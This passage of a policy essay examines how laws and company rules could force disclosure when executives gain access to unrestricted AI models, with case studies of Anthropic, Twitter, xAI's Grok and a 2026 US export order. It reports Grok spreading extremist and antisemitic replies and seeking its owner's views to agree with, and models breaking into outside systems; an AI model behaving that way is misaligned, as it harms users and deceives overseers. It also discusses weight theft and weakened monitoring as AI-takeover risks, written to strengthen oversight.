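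The policy amendment a week later comes closer to triggering these duties, but it changes an internal access policy, and the duties apply to the safety framework. The state laws define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so a lawyer could argue that it includes the internal policy. The company would reply that the policy only implements the published framework. Even if it lost that argument, the 30-day deadline would apply only if the company considered the amendment material.

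If it did, Californians could still wait 30 days to learn of the amendment, while the AI Office would receive the new version within a week. The company would have to justify the new rule in both cases, but it could do so without mentioning that three people had already broken the old one.

Other parts of these laws might catch the grant, but most of them miss it too:

- **Incident reports.** Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.
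- **Summaries of internal risk.** Large developers send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. If nobody assesses the risk of giving three people access, there is nothing to summarise. California also lets the company choose a different schedule, whereas New York and Illinois must agree to one.
- **Transparency reports.** Companies publish these when they make a new or substantially changed model available to outsiders, which an internal grant does not do.
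- **False statements.** A large developer may not make a materially misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, but it can avoid making one by keeping quiet.

The FRONTIER Act removes the requirement of death or injury from the definition of an incident. An earlier federal draft from June 2026 also had no harm requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the chief executive had copied the weights against the company's rules, the FRONTIER Act would require the company to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. But he uses the model through an interface and may never touch the weights. He could also claim that his access was authorised, since he had authorised it himself.

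A stricter framework would help only in part. All three states require a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the published framework barred the chief executive from unrestricted models, Friday's grant would immediately break the law, but the company would not have to report the violation. From 2028, an Illinois auditor would have to describe material deviations, though only in a yearly report.

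California's act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If such a contract required the company to keep a model's users secret, the company might not have to disclose an amendment that concerned those users. This gap is serious if, as Forethought worries, a head of state and an AI company might cooperate to seize power.

### Waivers of ethics codes for senior executives

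A rule in American securities law comes much closer to a duty to report the example grant. In 1999 the board of Enron, an energy company, set aside its code of ethics so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with Enron. Enron collapsed two years later. Congress responded in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 by making companies disclose whether they have a code of ethics for their top executives and any time they excuse an executive from it.

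A public company reports such a waiver under Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule covers waivers for the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the chief accounting officer. Within four business days, the company must disclose the waiver's nature and date and the name of the person who received it. It can post these details on its website instead if it has told investors in advance to look there.

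The definition of a waiver suits access rules better than anything in the AI laws. It includes the company's approval of a material departure from the code. It also includes an "implicit waiver", which occurs when an executive officer learns of a material departure and the company fails to act within a reasonable time. A similar definition for access rules would cover staff who notice three new names on an access list and do nothing. The company would have to report the departure even if it later amended the rules, because the duty arises from the departure.

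If Item 5.05 applied to the example grant, the notice would be due on Thursday, the day before the company amended its policy. It would name the chief executive but probably not his aides, unless one of them held a covered position.

The rule seems to have produced little disclosure in practice. In *Placebo Ethics*, Usha Rodrigues and Mike Stegemoller (2010) compared companies' waiver notices with their yearly disclosures of deals with their own executives. Many of the deals looked like the conflicts of interest that ethics codes are meant to cover, yet companies hardly ever reported a waiver. Rodrigues and Stegemoller call this disclosure arbitrage, because companies that had two ways to report the same conduct used the slower and less embarrassing one.

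Waivers may be rare partly because some executives avoid conduct that would need one, but that doesn't explain the deals that went ahead. A company can also write its code so that a deal complies if the right person approves it, which leaves nothing to waive. A chief executive who amends the access policy before using the model relies on the same technique.

### Reports on internal control

Public companies must also disclose each quarter any change that has materially affected, or is reasonably likely to materially affect, their internal control over financial reporting. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify each quarterly report. Once a year, management must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw serious enough that the company might fail to prevent or detect an important error in its accounts.

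*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Sarah Rice and David Weber, 2012) tested whether companies disclose weaknesses in their controls. It studied companies that later had to correct their accounts and whose original errors were linked to poor controls, so each had a weakness when it issued the faulty accounts. Only about a third disclosed one at the time, and the proportion fell over the years studied.

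Companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they were larger or needed to raise money, and more likely if their auditors had put in more effort or if they had recently replaced their managers or auditor. This last result fits the idea that people find it easier to report a problem they didn't create. It is also a reason to have someone other than the chief executive report on the chief executive's access.

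The study is limited as evidence about permission changes because it concerns weaknesses rather than the quarterly notices of changes, and it includes only companies whose errors came to light. Some managers may also have been unaware of the weakness, whereas a chief executive who asks for access knows he has it.

A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu (2015), *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found that after such companies corrected their accounts, lawsuits, SEC sanctions and the departure of managers were all more likely at those that had disclosed their weaknesses in advance. One explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't later claim they didn't know about it. Companies that disclosed may also have had worse problems, so the comparison doesn't prove that disclosure caused the penalties. It does suggest that companies had little reason to fear punishment for staying silent.

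### Which AI developers the securities rules reach

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, are public companies and already have to follow both rules. For a private AI developer, the duties generally begin when the SEC declares its registration effective, not when it files to sell shares. The company must then file Form 8-K and quarterly reports, but management's first full assessment of internal control isn't due until the second annual report.

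Even then, neither rule would normally cover the example grant. Access to an unrestricted model has nothing to do with financial reporting, and a typical code of ethics doesn't mention it. A company could change that by adding a sentence to its code that forbids executives to use unrestricted models except as the current access policy allows. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require listed companies to have a code that only the board or a board committee can waive for executive officers and directors. Companies must disclose those waivers within four business days. The exchange rules cover more people than Item 5.05, so they might also apply to a senior aide.

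This would need no new law, and investors could ask for it when a developer lists its shares. But the board could later remove the sentence, and disclosure arbitrage would still be tempting. If the code said only that executives must follow the access policy, the company could amend the policy instead of granting a waiver.

### Which permission changes a company should report

A duty written for permission changes could avoid several of these weaknesses, starting with the word "material". Every rule discussed so far except the EU code uses that word or a similar one to decide which changes count, and executives usually apply the test to their own conduct. A fixed list would leave less room for argument. A reasonable one might include:

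1. Any access to model weights or an unrestricted model for a senior executive, or for someone who works directly for one.
2. Any lasting access for someone else that no independent person approved.
3. Any reduction in the logging or monitoring of these models.
4. Any policy amendment that permits access the company has already given.

The example grant would appear on this list twice, under the first item on Friday and under the fourth a week later. The careful chief executive would also have to report, because the first item applies whether or not the policy allows the access. Similarly, executives who certify financial reports must tell the auditor and the board's audit committee about any fraud, "whether or not material", by managers with a significant role in internal control.

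The third item has to cover some changes that appear to tighten access. If the chief executive removed the safety team's access to the logs, fewer people would have access, but nobody independent would be monitoring those who still did.

As with a permission log, companies would first need to list everyone who already has access. To cover lapses in enforcement, the duty could include the implicit waiver, so that a breach counts as a new grant of access if a manager knows about it and leaves it in place for, say, two days.

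### Deadlines and recipients

Existing rules offer a range of deadlines. This is when each would require notice of a grant made at 9 p.m. on Friday:

| Deadline | Existing use | Notice due |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Safety incidents in New York and Illinois | Monday, 9 p.m. |
| Four business days | Waivers for senior executives | Thursday |
| 15 days | Safety incidents in California | The Saturday after the amendment is a week old |
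| 30 days | Amended frameworks in the three states | More than three weeks after the amendment |

Only the first two fall before the policy amendment, while the company would still have to admit that the access broke its rules. Software could send the basic facts much sooner, because the log entry already contains them, and a person could add an explanation within 72 hours. The reporting period should start when the access begins. California's reporting period for incidents starts when the company discovers one, which would invite disputes over when a company discovered something its chief executive did himself.

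The notice should go to at least one recipient outside management. A committee of independent directors could judge the stated reason better than most officials, but the chief executive may have helped choose its members. A government agency is more independent of the chief executive, although it may depend on the company's models. Sending it to both would make the notice harder for either to ignore.

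California's law requires large developers to share employees' anonymous safety complaints with officers and directors every quarter, but to withhold a complaint from any officer or director accused in it. A company could follow this precedent by excluding the chief executive from any discussion of a notice about the chief executive's own access.

### Who signs, and the penalty for silence

Someone should also sign a quarterly statement listing all the senior people who had access to an unrestricted model, or confirming that there were none. A false statement that nobody had access is harder to excuse as an oversight than a missing notice. In California and New York, such a false statement might also break the existing ban on misleading statements about compliance, if the framework restricted that access.

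The chief executive is the obvious person to sign the list of changes, but also has the most to hide. The head of security knows more about the system but reports to the chief executive. It might be better for both to sign, and for an independent director to confirm that an outsider had compared the list with the permission log. The administrator who makes each change could also be required to send the notice, with legal protection for doing so.

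The size of the penalty should depend on how likely a hidden grant is to come out. Let *D* be what a company loses when a grant becomes known, *F* the penalty for hiding it and *p* the chance that a hidden grant is discovered. A company that reports loses *D*. A company that stays silent loses *D* + *F* if somebody finds out, and nothing otherwise. Silence is the worse choice on average only if:

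```
p × (D + F) > D,   which means   F > D × (1 − p) / p
```

Suppose a company would lose a $5 million contract if a change became known. California allows a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, so even at that maximum the company would do better financially, on average, by staying silent unless the chance of discovery were above 83%. The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. If a court imposed that maximum for 100 days of silence, the threshold would fall to about 5%. Courts may impose far less than the maximum.

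A permission log that outsiders check raises *p*, the chance that a hidden grant is discovered, so a smaller penalty is enough. If outsiders would discover nine hidden grants out of ten, the penalty needs to be only a ninth of what the company would lose by reporting, compared with nine times that loss if they would discover one in ten. Without such a log, a reporting duty relies on heavy fines and on someone discovering hidden grants by chance.

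The company also pays the fine, not its chief executive, who may value the access more than the company values $1 million. Personal liability would be a better deterrent. An executive who wilfully certifies a false company financial report can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. The access could also end automatically if the recipient doesn't acknowledge the notice within a day, which would penalize a failure to respond without waiting for a court.

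### Attackers, trivial notices and emergencies

If public notices named the people with access, a foreign intelligence service would know whom to bribe or hack. Companies could instead publish a quarterly count of senior people with access and give the names to the directors and the agency. An agency that collected such lists from every developer would also be a tempting target. To reduce the harm from a leak, companies could send the agency salted hashes of the names and reveal a name only when an official asks.

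Too many notices could be nearly as bad as too few, as Cloudflare's noisy certificate alerts showed. Limiting the list of reportable changes mainly to those involving senior people and unrestricted models would keep the number of notices small. Severe penalties would push lawyers to report doubtful cases, which is another reason to prefer a fixed list to a test of whether a change is material.

A duty to notify needn't delay anyone in an emergency, since it doesn't require permission. An engineer repairing a failure could open access at once while the software sent the notice. If the access closed within an hour, the company could include it in the quarterly total instead of reporting it individually. Senior executives should not get this exemption, because they seldom repair servers and a chief executive could otherwise use the model for months without an individual notice by declaring an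 emergency every evening.

Staff would still have to maintain the list, and an executive with a legitimate reason to test an unrestricted model might decide the test wasn't worth the attention. That seems a small burden for a handful of people at companies with revenue above $500 million.

### What New York could require without a new law

New York may be able to create such a duty by regulation. The amended RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The act gives examples, including sending frameworks to the office, but does not limit the office to them.

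The office could also use the disclosure statement that the act already requires every large developer to file before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. If the company is privately held, the statement lists everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The law does not currently require the company to tell the state who can use its most dangerous models.

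Under the act, the statement must contain all the information the office requires. If the office required a list of senior people with access to unrestricted models, adding three names might count as a material change and oblige the company to file again. A company could object that the form is meant to identify the developer, and a court might agree. The penalty for failing to correct false information is only $1,000 a day, so hiding the example grant for a year would cost at most $365,000 under that clause.

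## Who can act on a revealed change, and what they have done

A notice that the chief executive has gained access to an unrestricted model achieves little unless someone who reads it has the power and the will to respond. Employees or outsiders learned of recent changes at Anthropic, Twitter and xAI, and responded in very different ways.

### Eight possible recipients

The table assumes that each recipient hears of the example grant through its usual channels.

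| Recipient | What it would learn | What it can do | How fast | What might hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board or trust | The names, dates and reason, if managers pass them on | Reverse the grant or dismiss the chief executive | Days | Directors may owe him their seats |
| Regulator | Whatever the law makes the company report | Demand records, or restrict a model where the law allows it | Hours to years | Few staff, political pressure, a government that relies on the models |
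| Attorney general | Published frameworks and employees' complaints | Sue for civil penalties | Months to years | Must show that the company broke a law |
| Large customer | Whatever its contract entitles it to know | Ask questions, suspend purchases or leave | Weeks to months | Few other suppliers, and confidentiality terms |
| Insurer | Answers on application forms, and audit reports | Raise the price, exclude a risk or contest a claim | Usually at the yearly renewal | Little data on losses of this kind |
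| Employee | Often the grant itself, on the night | Refuse, delay or report it | Minutes | Fear of dismissal, and doubt about whether the order is legitimate |
| Court | Records that the parties produce | Order the access to end, or award damages | Days for an emergency order, years for a judgment | Somebody with the right to sue has to bring a case |
| Press | What a source leaks or the company publishes | Tell everyone else | Hours | No right to see the company's records |

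The people who learn of a change first have the least authority to act on it. The administrator knows on Friday night that the chief executive has been granted access, but can't discipline him. A court could order him to give up the access, but it will learn of the grant only if somebody sues. The board comes closest to having both the knowledge and the authority, provided the notice doesn't have to go through the chief executive.

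None of them has the power browser makers had over Symantec, whose new certificates became useless once browsers rejected them. A large customer could get a weaker version of that power by writing the access rule into its contract, with a right to suspend payments if the company breaks it. An insurer could ask on its renewal form whether any senior executive has lasting access to an unrestricted model. A false answer might give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim, so the company's finance staff would have a reason to check the answer.

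### Anthropic's amendment of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) was the set of protections the company had promised for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic activated the standard eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4.

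Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude anyone who had or could request access to systems that process model weights. It called the change a minor revision and published it with a redline, a copy that marks what has changed. Under the company's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

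In the changelog, Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that the standard addressed:

- **Weapons:** the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A technique for bypassing the safeguards is more likely to cause that than theft, and the few employees who could steal the weights don't add much to the risk.
- **Automated research:** the danger from a model that can do a junior researcher's job is mainly that it might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

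Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after Anthropic activated the standard. He argued that the company had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights, so the exclusion might cover a large share of its technical staff. Criminal groups often get into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so a company that doesn't defend against insiders may also be less safe from outsiders. He also rejected both of the company's reasons, arguing that thieves might want a valuable model for other purposes and let it spread, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

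Greenblatt was also concerned about the timing, because a company that lowers a standard just before applying it may have been unable to meet the old one. He acknowledged that Anthropic might have complied throughout, perhaps with temporary measures, but outsiders had no way to check. The example grant raises a similar question, because the company there also amends a rule around the time it becomes inconvenient. A daily log of the security controls in force would help answer that question, whereas a redline shows only how the wording changed.

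Another commenter replied that late changes can be reasonable, because a company learns more about a poorly understood risk as the decision approaches and may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt accepted that this could sometimes happen, but thought companies should generally avoid late changes because they give the public no time to object. The commenter agreed that outsiders struggle to tell an honest judgement from a convenient one, and suggested a period for public comment before such changes take effect. A comment period would suit a published policy better than an urgent change to a setting.

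On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped a different promise, a 2023 commitment to define the next safety level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had a defined process for updating its policy. After publication, the company added that its current policy did contain thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete updated the article to include this and to clarify that a redline on Anthropic's site discussed the change. Journalists got answers within hours, but Anthropic did not restore the commitment, and they had no power to make it do so.

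The May footnote became relevant again in November, when Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could have staff extract Claude's weights from the data centres where those companies run it. Anthropic's policy promised protection from corporate espionage. The company's deputy head of security said it applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. He and a colleague also replied that the May amendment had put the threat Habryka described out of scope, a reading that counts some people at other companies as insiders.

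Habryka had thought the exclusion covered perhaps 50 to 100 people, and estimated that it covered 2,000 to 3,000 under Anthropic's reading. The colleague doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, but said he would push for clearer text. Anthropic had published the amendment, marked the changes and given its reasons, but six months later it still disagreed with a close reader about whom the amendment covered.

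Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version no longer lists specific controls for future capability levels, because the company found such lists too rigid. That may be sensible, but it makes any loosening of the policy harder to see. Greenblatt could object to the footnote because it was precise, and a company with a more general policy will need to amend it less often.

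The new version partly compensates for this by requiring the company's regular risk reports to discuss noteworthy changes in its protections, including temporary departures from them. The example grant might qualify if the report's writers knew about it and considered it noteworthy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give the report final approval.

### The order to open Twitter's systems

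In late 2022, soon after he bought Twitter, Elon Musk told employees to give "full access to everything" to outside writers working on the "Twitter Files", a series about the company's earlier editorial decisions. At the time, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order set strict requirements for how Twitter protected users' data.

Longtime security employees kept the writers from using Twitter's internal systems directly, according to the Sun Journal. The details come from a February 2024 letter from FTC chair Lina Khan to House Republicans. She wrote that Musk had directed employees to take actions that would have violated the FTC's privacy order, as MediaPost's *Twitter Staff Defied Musk To Protect Users' Privacy, FTC Says* reports. Bloomberg News' *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024) adds that the FTC's investigation was still open.

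The case resembles the example grant, except that the staff did not simply obey. The FTC order probably helped them, because an employee who warns a new owner that his instruction would break a federal order is protecting the company, not just offering an opinion that the instruction is unwise. An administrator at an AI company would have a much weaker argument if the only obstacle were an internal policy that the chief executive could amend.

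The FTC was already monitoring Twitter, but it looked into the writers' access after media reports in December 2022. Public Citizen's *Twitter's Potential Violations of the FTC Consent Decree* quoted a former employee who said Twitter's earlier policies would not have allowed an outsider such access. The group asked whether this access counted as a "covered incident", which Twitter would have had to report under the FTC's order. The access was easy to discover because the writers were publishing what they found. Journalists would have much less to notice if a chief executive used an unrestricted model privately.

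About 14 months passed between those media reports and Khan's letter, and the FTC came under attack in the meantime. In 2023 Twitter asked a court to end the order. According to Fox News, its filing cited testimony from a partner at Ernst & Young, the firm assessing Twitter's programme, who felt that the agency wanted to sway his findings before the work began. The House Judiciary Committee later published a report accusing the agency of harassing Musk and the company. Whatever their merits, these complaints show that a regulator that acts against a prominent executive may have to defend itself for years. The partner's testimony also suggests that freeing an assessor from the company's influence can expose it to pressure from the regulator.

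### What readers learned from Grok's instructions

xAI, another of Musk's companies, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions on X, the renamed Twitter. On 14 May 2025 Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes its statement, which put the change at about 3:15 a.m. and said it violated the company's policies.

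Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person who made the change had got around xAI's review process. It was the second time in four months that xAI had blamed an unauthorized change for Grok's behaviour. The company promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on each edit.

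By 8 July, readers had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to assume that information from the media was biased, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported their complaints in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. The same day, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". People connected the posts to another recent instruction in the prompt, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them. The Decoder reports that xAI removed that instruction that night.

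The published prompt gave outsiders a plausible explanation within hours, but that explanation may have been incomplete. xAI later blamed an update to other code, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update had brought outdated instructions back into use. A reader of the public prompt could see some of the text involved, but not the code that decided which instructions Grok received. Permission logs have the same weakness if they cover a model's own settings but not the staff groups whose membership determines who can access it.

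A week later xAI edited the prompt again, explaining that Grok, when asked for an opinion, had been searching for what xAI or Musk had said in order to agree with them. The same day, Willison (2025) found the relevant edit on GitHub, which added a line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis. The record let an outsider compare xAI's explanation with what it had changed. xAI had removed the instruction it blamed for a scandal, but according to The Decoder's account of its apology, it kept the instruction to assume media bias, even though users had complained about it.

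GitHub's histories are hash chains, so anyone who keeps a copy can detect a later rewrite. Confirming that Grok is running the published instructions would take something like hardware attestation. Grok's users could compare its public answers with those instructions, but they would have no such evidence if three executives gained access to an unrestricted model, because the company's public products would behave exactly as before.

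### How fast governments have moved

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone, and did so that night, as Fortune (2026) reported.

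The concern came from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). A business partner can therefore be an important recipient of information, particularly if it has the skill to test a model and the standing to get officials' attention.

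The order gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had uncovered a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

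Two weeks later, officials allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Even then, Mythos 5 went only to American organisations the government had approved.

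The episode shows that governments can sometimes act quickly enough to matter. It is less clear that an order like this would help against the example grant. The order applied to foreigners, so it would not have covered an American chief executive with two American aides. The department also acted on a reported flaw in a product, and it might never hear about a change to internal permissions. Acting quickly also has a drawback, because the company had to shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people before it could argue its case. A head of state who wanted an AI company's cooperation could use the same power as a threat.

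The European Commission has moved more slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's account of a Euronews report. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the Commission might also lack authority over a helpful-only model that staff use only for research.

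### Employees' reporting channels and legal protection

California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report a substantial danger to public safety or a violation of the act. They may report to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal regulator, but the act does not list journalists. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and legal fees (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

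The act covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. The administrator who granted access in the example might not qualify, because opening accounts is a different job. A member of the safety team who saw the three names on an access list probably would qualify.

The employee would still need a violation or a substantial danger to report. If the company's published framework barred executives from approving their own access, the grant would violate the act and the employee could cite the rule. Without such a rule, the employee would have to believe that three people's use of an existing model was a substantial danger. A precise framework therefore protects employees and gives auditors specific rules to test.

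Companies can offer more than the law requires. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously to a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report involving a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

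If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such requirement for reports about the chief executive. An employee could choose another recipient, but the executives on the list may all work for him. Extending the requirement to reports about him would be an easy improvement.

Employees also have to be able to notice a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped giving its unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and began giving them to at least 200 employees instead. The rest got a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is a good reason, and 200 is still a lot of people, but each such restriction leaves fewer employees able to tell that something is missing.

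A permission log would make reporting less risky. Daniel Berulis, the IT worker at the National Labor Relations Board, had to build his case on missing records, a cloud bill and a colleague's account of an order. An employee with a signed receipt for the example grant could give the attorney general evidence that the company would find hard to deny.

### Whether visibility deters executives

An executive who expects exposure will be deterred only if he also expects somebody to act on it. Let *G* be what the secret access is worth to him and *L* what he would lose if a recipient acted, perhaps his job. If *p* is the chance that a recipient learns of the grant and *q* is the chance that the recipient then acts, he does better on average by leaving the access alone only if:

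```
p × q × L > G
```

Suppose a log that outsiders check raises *p* from 10% to 90%, but the board would act only one time in ten. The log lowers the *L* needed to deter an executive from more than 100 times *G* to about 11 times *G*. That is a big improvement, but an executive who trusts his board not to act might still take the risk.

Sending the notice to more recipients helps if they decide independently. If three recipients each have a 10% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and *L* needs to be only about four times *G*. If all three wait to see what the board does, the chance stays close to 10%.

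Sceptics have good reasons to think *q* is low. Chief executives often influence who joins the board, and arrangements to prevent this can fall behind schedule. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by that November. In May 2025, Obsolete found only four directors in total on the company's website. Even formal independence may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and within five days agreed to take him back, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Any board that learned of the example grant would have to consider whether employees and investors would support the board against the chief executive.

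Competition may also make directors reluctant to punish a loosening of the rules that helps the company keep up with rivals. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower the safeguards it requires if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Under such a rule, evidence that one company has loosened its controls could give others a reason to do the same.

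But visibility can also lead companies to reduce risk. The July 2026 version commits Anthropic to match its competitors' risk reductions, delaying its own models if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risks. Companies can hardly make or keep such promises unless they can check one another's controls. Outside audits and tamper-evident records could supply some of the evidence, although rivals would be reluctant to share the details.

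The shortage of skilled regulators is more manageable because officials, like auditors, need specialists only for the few log entries that require judgement. The Commerce Department's order suggests that political will can matter more than the size of an agency's staff. The government might lack that will if the company's chief executive were an ally.

The cases give some idea of what happens when visibility fails to deter a change, but they can't show how often it succeeds, because an executive who gave up a plan for fear of exposure would leave nothing to report. Anthropic kept its amendment despite informed criticism. xAI reversed a change quickly, but only after its chatbot had embarrassed it in front of millions of people. Twitter's employees did the most to limit what their chief executive had ordered, and they acted before the FTC or the press knew about it.
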